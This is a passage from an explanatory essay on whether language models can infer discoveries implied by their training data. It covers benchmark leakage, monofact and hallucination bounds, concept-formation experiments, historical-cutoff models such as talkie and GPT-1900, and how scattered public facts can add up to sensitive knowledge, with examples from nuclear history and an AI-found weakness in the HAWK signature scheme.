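Accuracy varied widely even within this field. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on a task about detecting abusive comments and 0.39 on one about identifying dog breeds.

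### Did the models already know?

A test of this kind works only if the answer was not in the model's training data. Luo and colleagues used a standard measure to check whether their models had memorised the abstracts, and found no sign of it. But for models whose training data they knew, the measure gave similar values for papers in that data and papers outside it. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because models store scientific papers as general patterns. The similar values could also mean that the measure can't detect whether a paper was in the training data.

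Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found a similar weakness in two related measures, which sorted documents by period and type rather than by whether a model had seen them. They also showed that a model can score above chance without any knowledge of the future. They gave models a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 (0.5 is chance) on quarters from 2012 to 2024, because its guesses happened to line up with periods of stronger or weaker growth. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore argue for comparing a model with others that cannot know the outcome.

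Luo and colleagues report that a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the BrainBench test items excluded, also beat the experts. This is better evidence against leakage than the memorisation measure. But leakage may explain part of other results. *AssayBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which genes will matter in laboratory screens. General language models scored highest on the main test, but on the newest screens their scores fell more than those of a network trained specifically for the task, possibly because the language models had read about some of the older screens.

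Recent work reduces the risk that models have already seen the results they are asked to predict. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) uses 1,585 pairs of research ideas in which at least one idea appeared after the base model's knowledge cutoff. Bansal and colleagues reduce it further by using experiments that nobody had run before the test. But their tasks came from old public competitions, so the models had probably read about similar experiments.

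### Estimating what a corpus has not shown

All these tests need a list of later discoveries to score against, but statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed without one. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings in a notebook, and 30 species appear exactly once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is then about 30/1,000, or 3%.

This is because the next bird is in nearly the same position as a sighting removed from the notebook at random. In 30 cases out of 1,000, the removed sighting's species will not appear among the rest, so the next bird has about the same chance of being a new species. This is the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

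The same calculation works for facts. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate is

μ̂ = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N,

where N is the number of training documents, assuming one fact in each. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of unseen truths. If μ̂ is 0.2, about one in five new documents from the same source will state a fact that the model has not seen. The estimate gives no clue to what those facts are.

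### Why a good predictor makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this estimate to explain why language models invent facts. The result applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule.

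The result also depends on calibration. It rains on about 30% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it gives a certain probability appear, on average, with that probability in the source of its training data.

A calibrated model has to leave room for facts it has not seen, because they make up a share of about μ̂ of the source. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. There are many lunches a person could have eaten last Tuesday, but they ate only one. So nearly all of the probability the model sets aside for new facts goes to false statements. With probability at least 1 − δ,

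f(H) ≥ μ̂ − CE − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N).

Here f(H) is the probability that the model's output is false, and CE is the model's calibration error, from 0 to 1. There are at most e^(−m) true statements for every false one, so a larger m means truths are rarer. The bound fails with probability at most δ, which we choose. The last two terms are tiny when truths are rare and N is large, so f(H) is at least roughly the monofact rate minus the calibration error.

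If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about. The titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent them. Models do invent titles, so there must be other causes.

Developers can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, did this in controlled experiments by concentrating the model's probability on facts it had learned well.

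### A frontier of possible truths

A scientist who proposes a new compound makes a statement that appears in no document. Luo and colleagues note that an output considered a hallucination when a model recalls old facts may be a prediction when the question is about the future. Kalai and Vempala's theory does not allow for such predictions because it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. True statements are so rare that this likelihood is close to zero, so under the theory no model could discover anything.

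Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They divide statements into those in the training data, a "frontier" of plausible candidates, and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Given the training data, each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. For example, a compound that resembles several known ones might be on the frontier, and a random string of elements would be in the remainder.

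One consequence follows directly. If between α and β of the model's frontier output is true, then the expected number of discoveries for each frontier error is between

α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

A model that makes discoveries must therefore also make errors at the frontier of knowledge. Its error rate there depends on how well the existing data separate true candidates from false ones.

The other results set limits on discovery itself. Let D be the expected probability that the model's output is a discovery, meaning a true frontier statement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ceiling is

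D ≤ β × [μ̂ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N)].

The floor needs one more quantity, the leakage ρ. This is the share of the model's unseen output that falls in the remainder instead of on the frontier. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D ≥ α(1 − ρ) × [μ̂ − CE − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)].

The other symbols mean the same as before, except that m now describes only the remainder. The monofact rate appears in both formulas. It measures how much a model has to invent in Kalai and Vempala's theory, and here it also measures how much the model could discover.

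### The bounds with numbers in them

Suppose a model trains on N = 1,000,000 documents with a monofact rate of 0.2 and has a calibration error of 0.02. Frontier statements have a 10% to 50% chance of being true (α = 0.1, β = 0.5), the leakage is 0.4, and we accept a 5% chance that a bound fails (δ = 0.05). Let m be large enough that its term is negligible.

For the ceiling, the square root is about 0.0035, so

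D ≤ 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.02 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.112.

For the floor, the square root is about 0.0054, so

D ≥ 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0054) ≈ 0.010.

Somewhere between one output in 95 and one in nine would be a discovery, with between 0.11 and 1 discoveries for each frontier error.

That last range leaves out the errors from leakage. In the floor calculation, about 0.175 of the model's output is unseen. Of this, 0.070 leaks into the remainder, where nearly everything is false. The other 0.105 is on the frontier and includes only 0.010 that is true. The model makes about 16 errors for each discovery, so it would need a reliable checker that is easy to run.

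The gap between the floor and the ceiling comes mostly from α and β, which nobody knows how to measure. If α were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the floor would fall to 0.001 and the ceiling would not change. Both bounds are shares of what the model writes, so a ceiling of 11% does not mean that the model can reach 11% of what science has yet to discover.

### Materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, to test whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries. In the materials test, a model received a list of elements, some desired properties and the geometry of a crystal with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy.

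The researchers built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They first trained each model on 10,000 examples, then on 4,000 more with written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. As the monofact rate increased from 0 to 1, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b recovered in at least one of 16 tries rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. Without the crystal geometry, the share rose from 13.9% to 20.6%.

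In the genomics test, the model had to find the single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would change the stretch's activity in three cell types by specified amounts. No later database existed to test against, so the researchers set aside random examples from a dataset released after both models' knowledge cutoffs. Discoveries again rose steadily with the monofact rate for both models.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also looked for other explanations. A higher monofact rate usually means a more varied training set, so they kept every set at 10,000 examples from 5,000 chemical systems (sets of elements) and changed only how many systems appeared once. Discoveries still rose as that number increased. When they went through the second-stage training data three or five times, calibration error grew with the monofact rate and the benefit of monofacts disappeared, as the floor formula would suggest.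 Training on DNA alone did little for materials at any monofact rate.

These are careful experiments, but they support the theory less directly than they seem to. The theory defines a monofact as a statement that appears once, whereas the materials test counts chemical systems that appear once. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, belong to the same system, hydrogen and oxygen. A training set with a "monofact rate" of zero can therefore be full of formulas that each appear only once, and formulas are what the researchers count as discoveries. The experiments show that spreading examples over many rarely seen systems helps, which is useful to know but not quite what the theorem describes.

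The model also recovered 21.3% of the materials when the monofact rate was zero. This figure is not the probability D in the formulas, because the model had 16 tries and a detailed prompt. Even so, most of its success must have come from something other than the monofacts in these training sets, such as its earlier training or the clues in the prompt.

The gain on later materials doesn't match the theory's explanation either. According to the theory, more monofacts should make a model produce more unseen statements, some true and some false. This happened on 2024 materials held back from training. On the 2025 materials, however, 98% to 99% of the output was already unseen at every monofact rate, and the share of output that was correct rose instead. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the data, since the mix of elements in the 2025 materials differed from the training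 data about 13 times as much as the mix in the held-back 2024 materials did. They accept that their theorem need not hold after such a change, but new science often brings changes of this sort.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that each document contains one statement, whereas a scientific paper may contain hundreds. Kalai and Vempala say that extra notation would remove this assumption. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, also set aside the difference between a document and its facts because the mathematics doesn't need it. They are probably right about the mathematics, but in a real corpus it is hard to decide what counts as one statement. "Fish oil makes blood less viscous" might appear in ten papers, but the exact change in viscosity in one group of patients appears in only one. The more finely we divide papers into statements, the higher the monofact rate. The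 theorem also assumes independent draws, but the statements in a paper depend on each other.

The frontier is a bigger problem, because the theory assumes it exists without deriving it from the text. The formulas don't determine which statements are on it or why their chance of being true is at least α, which is the main question about implied knowledge. Swanson found a frontier statement when he noticed that two sets of papers fitted together, and the theory begins after that step. The proofs also require that the model never give a frontier statement about the same probability as one it has seen. This is a strong condition, since a good model might give a plausible new compound the same probability as an obscure one that appeared once in its training data.

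Scoring by exact recovery can both undercount and overcount discoveries. A model gets no credit for a different formula that meets every requirement, or for a good material that nobody has recorded yet. But it gets full credit for matching a database entry, even though the Materials Project consists largely of calculated properties, so an entry does not show that anyone has made the material. The prompt also lists the elements, which leaves the model to work out their proportions, a much smaller discovery than deciding which elements to combine. With that list alone, gpt-oss-20b still recovered 13.9% of the materials at the highest monofact rate.

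### A fraction of what?

The fraction of later knowledge that earlier text implied depends on the field. For theorems, it is 100% if "implied" means following from accepted axioms. In biology, very little follows with certainty from earlier papers, so it is more useful to ask how likely a later result was, given those papers.

The date of the training data also matters. In the thermoelectric test, the programs trained on more recent abstracts made better predictions. A result that can't be predicted in one year may be easy to guess five years later, once other scientists have published the intermediate findings. In the materials test, 72% of the 2025 formulas belonged to chemical systems absent from the training data, although the two copies of the database were less than a year apart.

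The answer probably depends most on what counts as implied. Models were right 81% of the time when they had to choose between two results, and at most 26% of the time when they often had to supply the result themselves. Nobody has measured how often a model would also have thought of the experiment. The list of later discoveries is also incomplete, because it contains only what people chose to study and managed to publish. If one of the two neglected materials in the 2009 top five turns out to be an excellent thermoelectric, the abstracts of 2008 implied a discovery that nobody could have counted in 2019.

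## Whether a model can form a concept its data lack

CuGaTe₂ was a new thermoelectric, but the word "thermoelectric" was already in the abstracts, and the program only had to find which formulas belonged near it. Other discoveries need an idea that no earlier text contains. Zahavy claims that language models cannot supply such an idea in physics.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a more general reason for doubt, which Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) discuss in *Nothing from Something*. He argued that to learn a concept, a mind has to form a hypothesis about it, and it can state hypotheses only in the concepts it already has. So it can't gain a more powerful set of concepts by learning. Taken at face value, the argument applies to people too, yet people arrived at the number zero. The psychologist Susan Carey suggests that language helps people form new concepts. Many children can recite the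 numbers up to ten before they can hand over six objects on request, so the word "six" starts as a placeholder and gets its meaning later.

Researchers have tested whether models can do anything similar by removing a single concept from the training data, showing models observations without the law that explains them, and training models only on text written before a discovery.

### Arithmetic without zero

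People took a very long time to develop the seemingly simple idea of zero. The Babylonians used a mark to distinguish 3601 from 61 in their base-60 notation, but they did not treat the mark as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave the first formal definition of zero as a number in 628.

Zeng and colleagues trained small networks on 10,000 sums with two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of the sums had zero as a term or as the answer, although the symbol 0 did appear in answers such as 10 and 20. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. Some of the networks had first learned English from web pages. To keep mathematics out of those pages, the researchers wrote most numbers as words and removed any page that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45% of the collection.

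None of the networks learned to handle zero when their training data lacked it. The larger ones, which had 124 million weights like the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, kept getting better at ordinary sums but did not improve on zero. When the training data included 64 sums containing zero, the network also trained on English got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Training on English cut the number of examples needed for a given accuracy by about 48.5%.

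This is decent evidence that language helps a network pick up a new symbol, but much weaker evidence about inventing concepts. None of the 10,000 training answers began with a 0, so training taught the networks not to answer 0, the correct answer to 3 − 3, by penalising any probability they gave it. The networks also had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

When the researchers withheld digits other than zero in the same way, nine was also very hard, and so was seven in base-8 arithmetic, while digits in the middle of the range were easier. Nine is not conceptually strange. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a network fills in a missing digit from its neighbours, and digits at either end have fewer neighbours.

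The most awkward result, reported in the appendix, is that two existing models with a billion weights each, from the Llama and Pythia families, also failed the test. Both had been trained on a great deal of ordinary text about zero, but the researchers replaced every digit and sign with a new symbol, so the models couldn't use what they had learned about the old ones. They had the concept but failed to connect it to an unfamiliar symbol. Because a network can fail the test even when it has the concept, the test is a poor guide to whether a network could have invented it.

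### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits ends up with anything like it.

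Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and its predictions were badly wrong. In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. Given the answers of a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

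Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb. They found something similar with a model that plays the board game Othello. It almost always makes legal moves but often gets the board wrong when asked to reconstruct it. The wrong board frequently allows the same legal moves as the right one, so the model had learned only as much about the board as its task required.

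Little in the orbit model's training data required it to learn more than ellipses. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, and according to their appendix, they computed each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse. Newton's law could not have improved predictions on such data. A fairer comparison with Newton would include orbits that are not ellipses.

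Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the values of the force at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining positions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they too failed to apply a concept they had.

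### What changed when the design changed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure to three choices in its design.

The first was the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Before training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined its internal representation of a circular orbit, they found four fuzzy clouds. A model that can't measure distance accurately can't calculate a force that depends on distance. In a simpler test with waves, the error in the learned map followed

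1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Using plain numbers instead of bins solves this problem, but because the model feeds its own predictions back in as input, small errors build up until the planet falls into its sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from small errors. With the best settings for each method, plain numbers then gave better predictions than bins.

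The model still found Kepler's law rather than Newton's. Its internal activity closely matched the size and shape of the ellipse (R² of about 0.998) and matched the force less well (about 0.9). The remaining design choice was how far back the model could look. With 100 earlier positions, it could fit an ellipse and continue along it. When the researchers let it see only two positions, its activity matched the force better than the ellipse, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999.

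Newton's laws show why this works. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − (GM / |r_now|³) × r_now × Δt²,

where r is the position measured from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A model with only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it has to work out the pull.

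The original failure therefore came from a particular design, not a general limit on transformers. But the researchers relied heavily on Newtonian physics in their solution. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs two. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass. With different masses, two positions would not be enough, because they give only the planet's place and velocity, and finding the sun's mass requires knowing how the velocity changes. As the researchers acknowledge, the network never produced a written law. They found the force inside it by looking for it, and someone who didn't know about forces would not have known what to look for.

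The models that could use inputs from further back also made more accurate long-range predictions, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured Keplerian models over Newtonian ones.

### When a model already knows the answer

Large language models have read so much physics that it is hard to tell whether they have discovered a rule or remembered it. One solution is to test them on an invented world with different physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ten to twelve observations from such a world, written in everyday language. The models had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations, and review their own work.

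In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops when nothing pushes it. The models passed 6 of 15 runs there and 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics. They passed none in a third world, which has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. There they nearly always got the direction of a change right, but often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a run contained an error, the model missed it on review at least two-thirds of the time.

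The samples are small, and language models did most of the marking, with people stepping in when these markers disagreed too much. Still, the results fit the mixed success of the AI system that ARIA tested in artificial worlds. The tested models could sometimes form unfamiliar rules, but they had trouble sticking to them when familiar ones were available.

Disguising a real discovery tests a model less well than inventing a world, because the model may still recognise the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could tell which of two explanations was a reinterpretation of the evidence, as Einstein's was of Lorentz's equations, in three historical cases and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time when the researchers renamed everything, close to the 50% expected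 from guessing. Even then, it got relativity right every time, because the square root in Lorentz's equations is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

### The Einstein test

If a model can recognize a theory as famous as relativity even in disguise, the alternative is to test a model that has never read about it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People now call this the Einstein test.

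A more detailed version of the test applies to any major discovery. A committee of experts picks the discovery without telling the developers and assembles what people knew before it was made. The AI system learns from that material alone. The committee then describes the problems that troubled scientists at the time, without pointing to the clue that later turned out to matter. The system can request experiments. If an experiment was possible at the time, the committee supplies the result. If not, the system has to suggest another way. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

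Testing Zahavy's jump requires a training cutoff earlier than 1911. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could read the premise that Zahavy thinks it could not invent. The test would then cover only the long work of getting from that premise to the final equations, though this would still be a remarkable achievement for a model.

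Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla gave it four physics problems, and some of its answers partly arrived at the later theories, though he has doubts about how much this shows. Shalyt and colleagues mention the project, called Machina Mirabilis, as a recent attempt at the kind of test Hassabis proposed.

There are good reasons to share Hla's doubts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several historical models, including GPT-1900 and the team's own TypewriterLM, which learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The table shows the models' scores on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The last column shows how many events from before its cutoff each model could describe and date correctly after extra training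 in answering questions.

| Model | Text up to | Weights (billion) | Easier science | Harder science | Past events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 51% | 28% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% | not tested |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A person who couldn't answer school science questions would be very unlikely to discover relativity, so nobody would conclude much from their failure to do so.

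Part of the gap comes from language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in nineteenth-century prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%. But just over half of the gap between the two models remained.

### talkie, and programs for a machine it had never read about

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest model in this group. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. That text included general relativity, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Its developers would like to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 account of a general computing machine.

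One test comes fairly close to asking for a new concept. Researchers gave historical models a few short Python programs as examples and asked for new ones. Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so the training text contained no programs. The models solved a few problems when they had 100 tries at each, and improved slowly with size. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

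That answer differs from the example by one character, and Levine and colleagues say that all the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Still, the answer suggests that the model could apply the idea of undoing an operation in a notation it had never seen, though that is a much smaller achievement than inventing the notation.

As a control, the researchers also built a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of training computation that learned from modern web pages. talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans probably explain some of the rest. Models trained on old text from conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. The scanning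 software garbles ordinary prose such as *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and is unlikely to do better with equations, which is a serious handicap for a test in physics.

Model size affects even knowledge of the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods. On its knowledge questions, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6, while the current models Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94.4 and 98.2.

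### How later knowledge gets in

A cutoff is useful only if the training data contain nothing written after it, which is hard to ensure. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our* gives the example of a book from 1925 with a new preface from 1960. Library catalogues can also list the wrong date. Levine and colleagues trained a program to find such documents, but an earlier version of talkie could still list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the current version has some information about the Second World War.

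Luo and colleagues found the source of two leaks in their own model, which had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from later volumes of series that began before 1913, which got into the training data because the catalogue gave every volume the date of the first. Scientific journals are series too, so the same mistake could easily let in a paper on relativity.

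The available checks can miss leaks like these. One check measures how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years, since a model with a real cutoff should predict later ones less well. talkie passes this check despite its leaks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports a similar decline in a model whose training collection included the later history used for the test. Models trained on old text may simply be worse at predicting later writing.

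Another check for leakage is to ask models about later events. In Luo and colleagues' tests, no model could both describe and date more than 0.1% of these events, and under a looser standard the highest figure was 0.9%. But the models also recall few of the events their training data should cover. GPT-1900 recalled 6%, so its low leakage score partly reflects poor recall. A larger model would recall more of any leaked material. Asking for an opinion is even less reliable. When The Decoder asked talkie whether there would be a second world war, it answered that one was unlikely.

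Even one leak could decide the result of the Einstein test. An editor's footnote explaining that gravity is the curvature of spacetime would give the model most of the answer, though it would hardly affect the model's score on questions about historical events.

### Who asks the question, and who marks the answer

Modern knowledge also gets in after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. There is no large collection of chats from 1900, so GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Levine and colleagues started training talkie with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers and trained it towards the ones rated higher. They acknowledge that this brings in modern habits, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training.

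A modern model used as a judge can pass on knowledge as well as style. Each time it picks the better of two answers, it can transmit up to one bit of information, so ten thousand choices could in principle carry about 1,250 characters of text, enough for many equations. In practice the amount would be far smaller, and Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, which has little to do with physics. A judge that rated answers to physics problems during training would be a much greater concern.

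Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which every answer in the training examples could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped to write some of the questions and select the examples. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, so the restriction doesn't seem to have hurt performance much.

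Judges can also mark the final test too generously, because anyone who knows relativity can read it into a vague sentence about gravity and motion. If a small model produces such a sentence by luck in 1% of its answers, 300 answers have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Showing only that one would make the model seem to have worked out relativity.

The prompt can give away just as much. Suppose its writer describes a man in a closed, falling elevator and asks what the man could conclude about gravity. The writer has already picked the right thought experiment out of the many that lead nowhere, which on Zahavy's account was Einstein's main contribution. Even someone who only lists puzzling experimental results tells the model which results are worth investigating. In 1900 nobody had such a list, and many puzzling results had mundane explanations.

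### What a fair test would need

A fair test would first check that the model has learned the physics of its period, by having it solve problems from textbooks of the time and explain what Maxwell and Lorentz had done. That requires better sources than the present models have. Luo and colleagues' corpus and talkie's are both almost entirely English, although Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German. The scientific papers of the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of Luo and colleagues' corpus.

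We would also need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the same kind of text up to about 1925. If the later model couldn't explain general relativity even with accounts of it in its training data, we could conclude nothing about discovery from the earlier model's failure.

The prompt should mix puzzles that led to a new theory with puzzles that did not, and people who don't know the intended answer should check it for hints. The developers should report how many answers the model produced and grade them on their equations and numbers. If the training data end in 1911, the bending of starlight would be an ideal test. Einstein's published figure that year was half the correct one, so a model that had found the theory would give twice his figure instead of copying it. Testing several discoveries would be better than testing one, since everybody prepares for relativity.

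Nobody has run a test like this. Because of the leaks and hints, the partial successes so far can't show that models form new concepts. The failures can't show that models are unable to, since the models tested were small, and small models fail at many things that larger ones do easily. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-1900 or talkie, and also had long training in reasoning.

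It may be impossible to build a historical model of that quality from old text alone. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough to match the original ChatGPT of 2022. The supply of text from before 1911 must be smaller, and no one can write more of it. Developers could try to compensate with better training methods or artificial exercises, but they would have to avoid using modern models for that work too.

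Artificial worlds avoid the shortage, since researchers can make as many as they like, but they have to be rich enough to need a new concept and strange enough that the model can't reuse one it already has. Researchers could also test current models on current problems by recording their proposals now and comparing them with what scientists find later. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but it could take decades to learn which proposals were right. A model might also fail because no simple theory is left to find, which Shalyt and colleagues would check with historical tests or artificial worlds.

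## When harmless public facts add up to dangerous knowledge

Causing harm rarely requires a concept as new as curved spacetime. Much of the worry about AI and weapons is that a model might gather individually harmless facts and combine them for someone who could not have done so alone. How much a model adds depends on where the dangerous knowledge was to begin with.

Some dangerous knowledge is stated in one place, such as a published method for breaking a code. A reader only has to find the page and understand it. Other dangerous knowledge is scattered, so every part is published but no single document contains them all. For example, a family's address, its holiday dates and a photograph of the key under its flowerpot may be on three different websites, and a burglar could combine them to plan a break-in.

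Knowledge can also be implied by a set of documents without being stated in any of them. Someone who gathers the documents still has to draw the conclusion, and may get it wrong. Finally, some knowledge is absent from text. It may depend on an unpublished measurement or on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

These labels only make sense relative to a particular body of text. A weapon design may be stated in full in a government archive but only implied by the books in a public library.

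### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with a few good physicists and no access to secrets could design an atomic bomb. Three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience took part, though one left early. They could read only the open literature. When the experiment ended in 1967, after roughly three person-years of work, they had a design that senior staff later told them would have worked.

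The design was new to the physicists but had been invented before, a distinction Boden makes about creative ideas. The design is good evidence that the open literature of the 1960s implied a workable bomb. But the physicists had help that a real Nth country would not have had. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and experienced weapons staff told them what the result would have been. They could therefore check their ideas with people who already knew the answer. The exercise also ended with a design on paper, so nobody had to obtain the materials or build anything.

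Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a physics degree, did something similar in the late 1970s. He used unclassified documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants to piece together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish it. The US government sued in March 1979, arguing that even if parts of the article were public, it was dangerous because it set out concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

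The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. *The Progressive* published the article in November and soon afterwards corrected a detail Morland had got wrong. Unlike the Livermore physicists, he had no one to check his work, though the lawsuit gave readers some reason to think he was broadly right.

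US Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that would itself qualify for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. That is close to a legal definition of implied knowledge. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not stop a private person from compiling newspaper articles. The case against *The Progressive* rested on a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

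### What public mathematics implied about HAWK

In cryptography, published work can imply that a system is weak years before anyone notices. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a US encryption standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Their attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before anyone designed SIKE.

An AI model has now made a comparable discovery. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which show who sent a message, and was designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK after it had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not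 an expert in this branch of cryptography. Earlier papers had proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but they left open whether this was possible for HAWK. The model found a way to do it, although one copy had rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second copy made it work.

The expected work to break the smallest version of HAWK, which the designers had offered as a challenge, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as promised, which would have reduced the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

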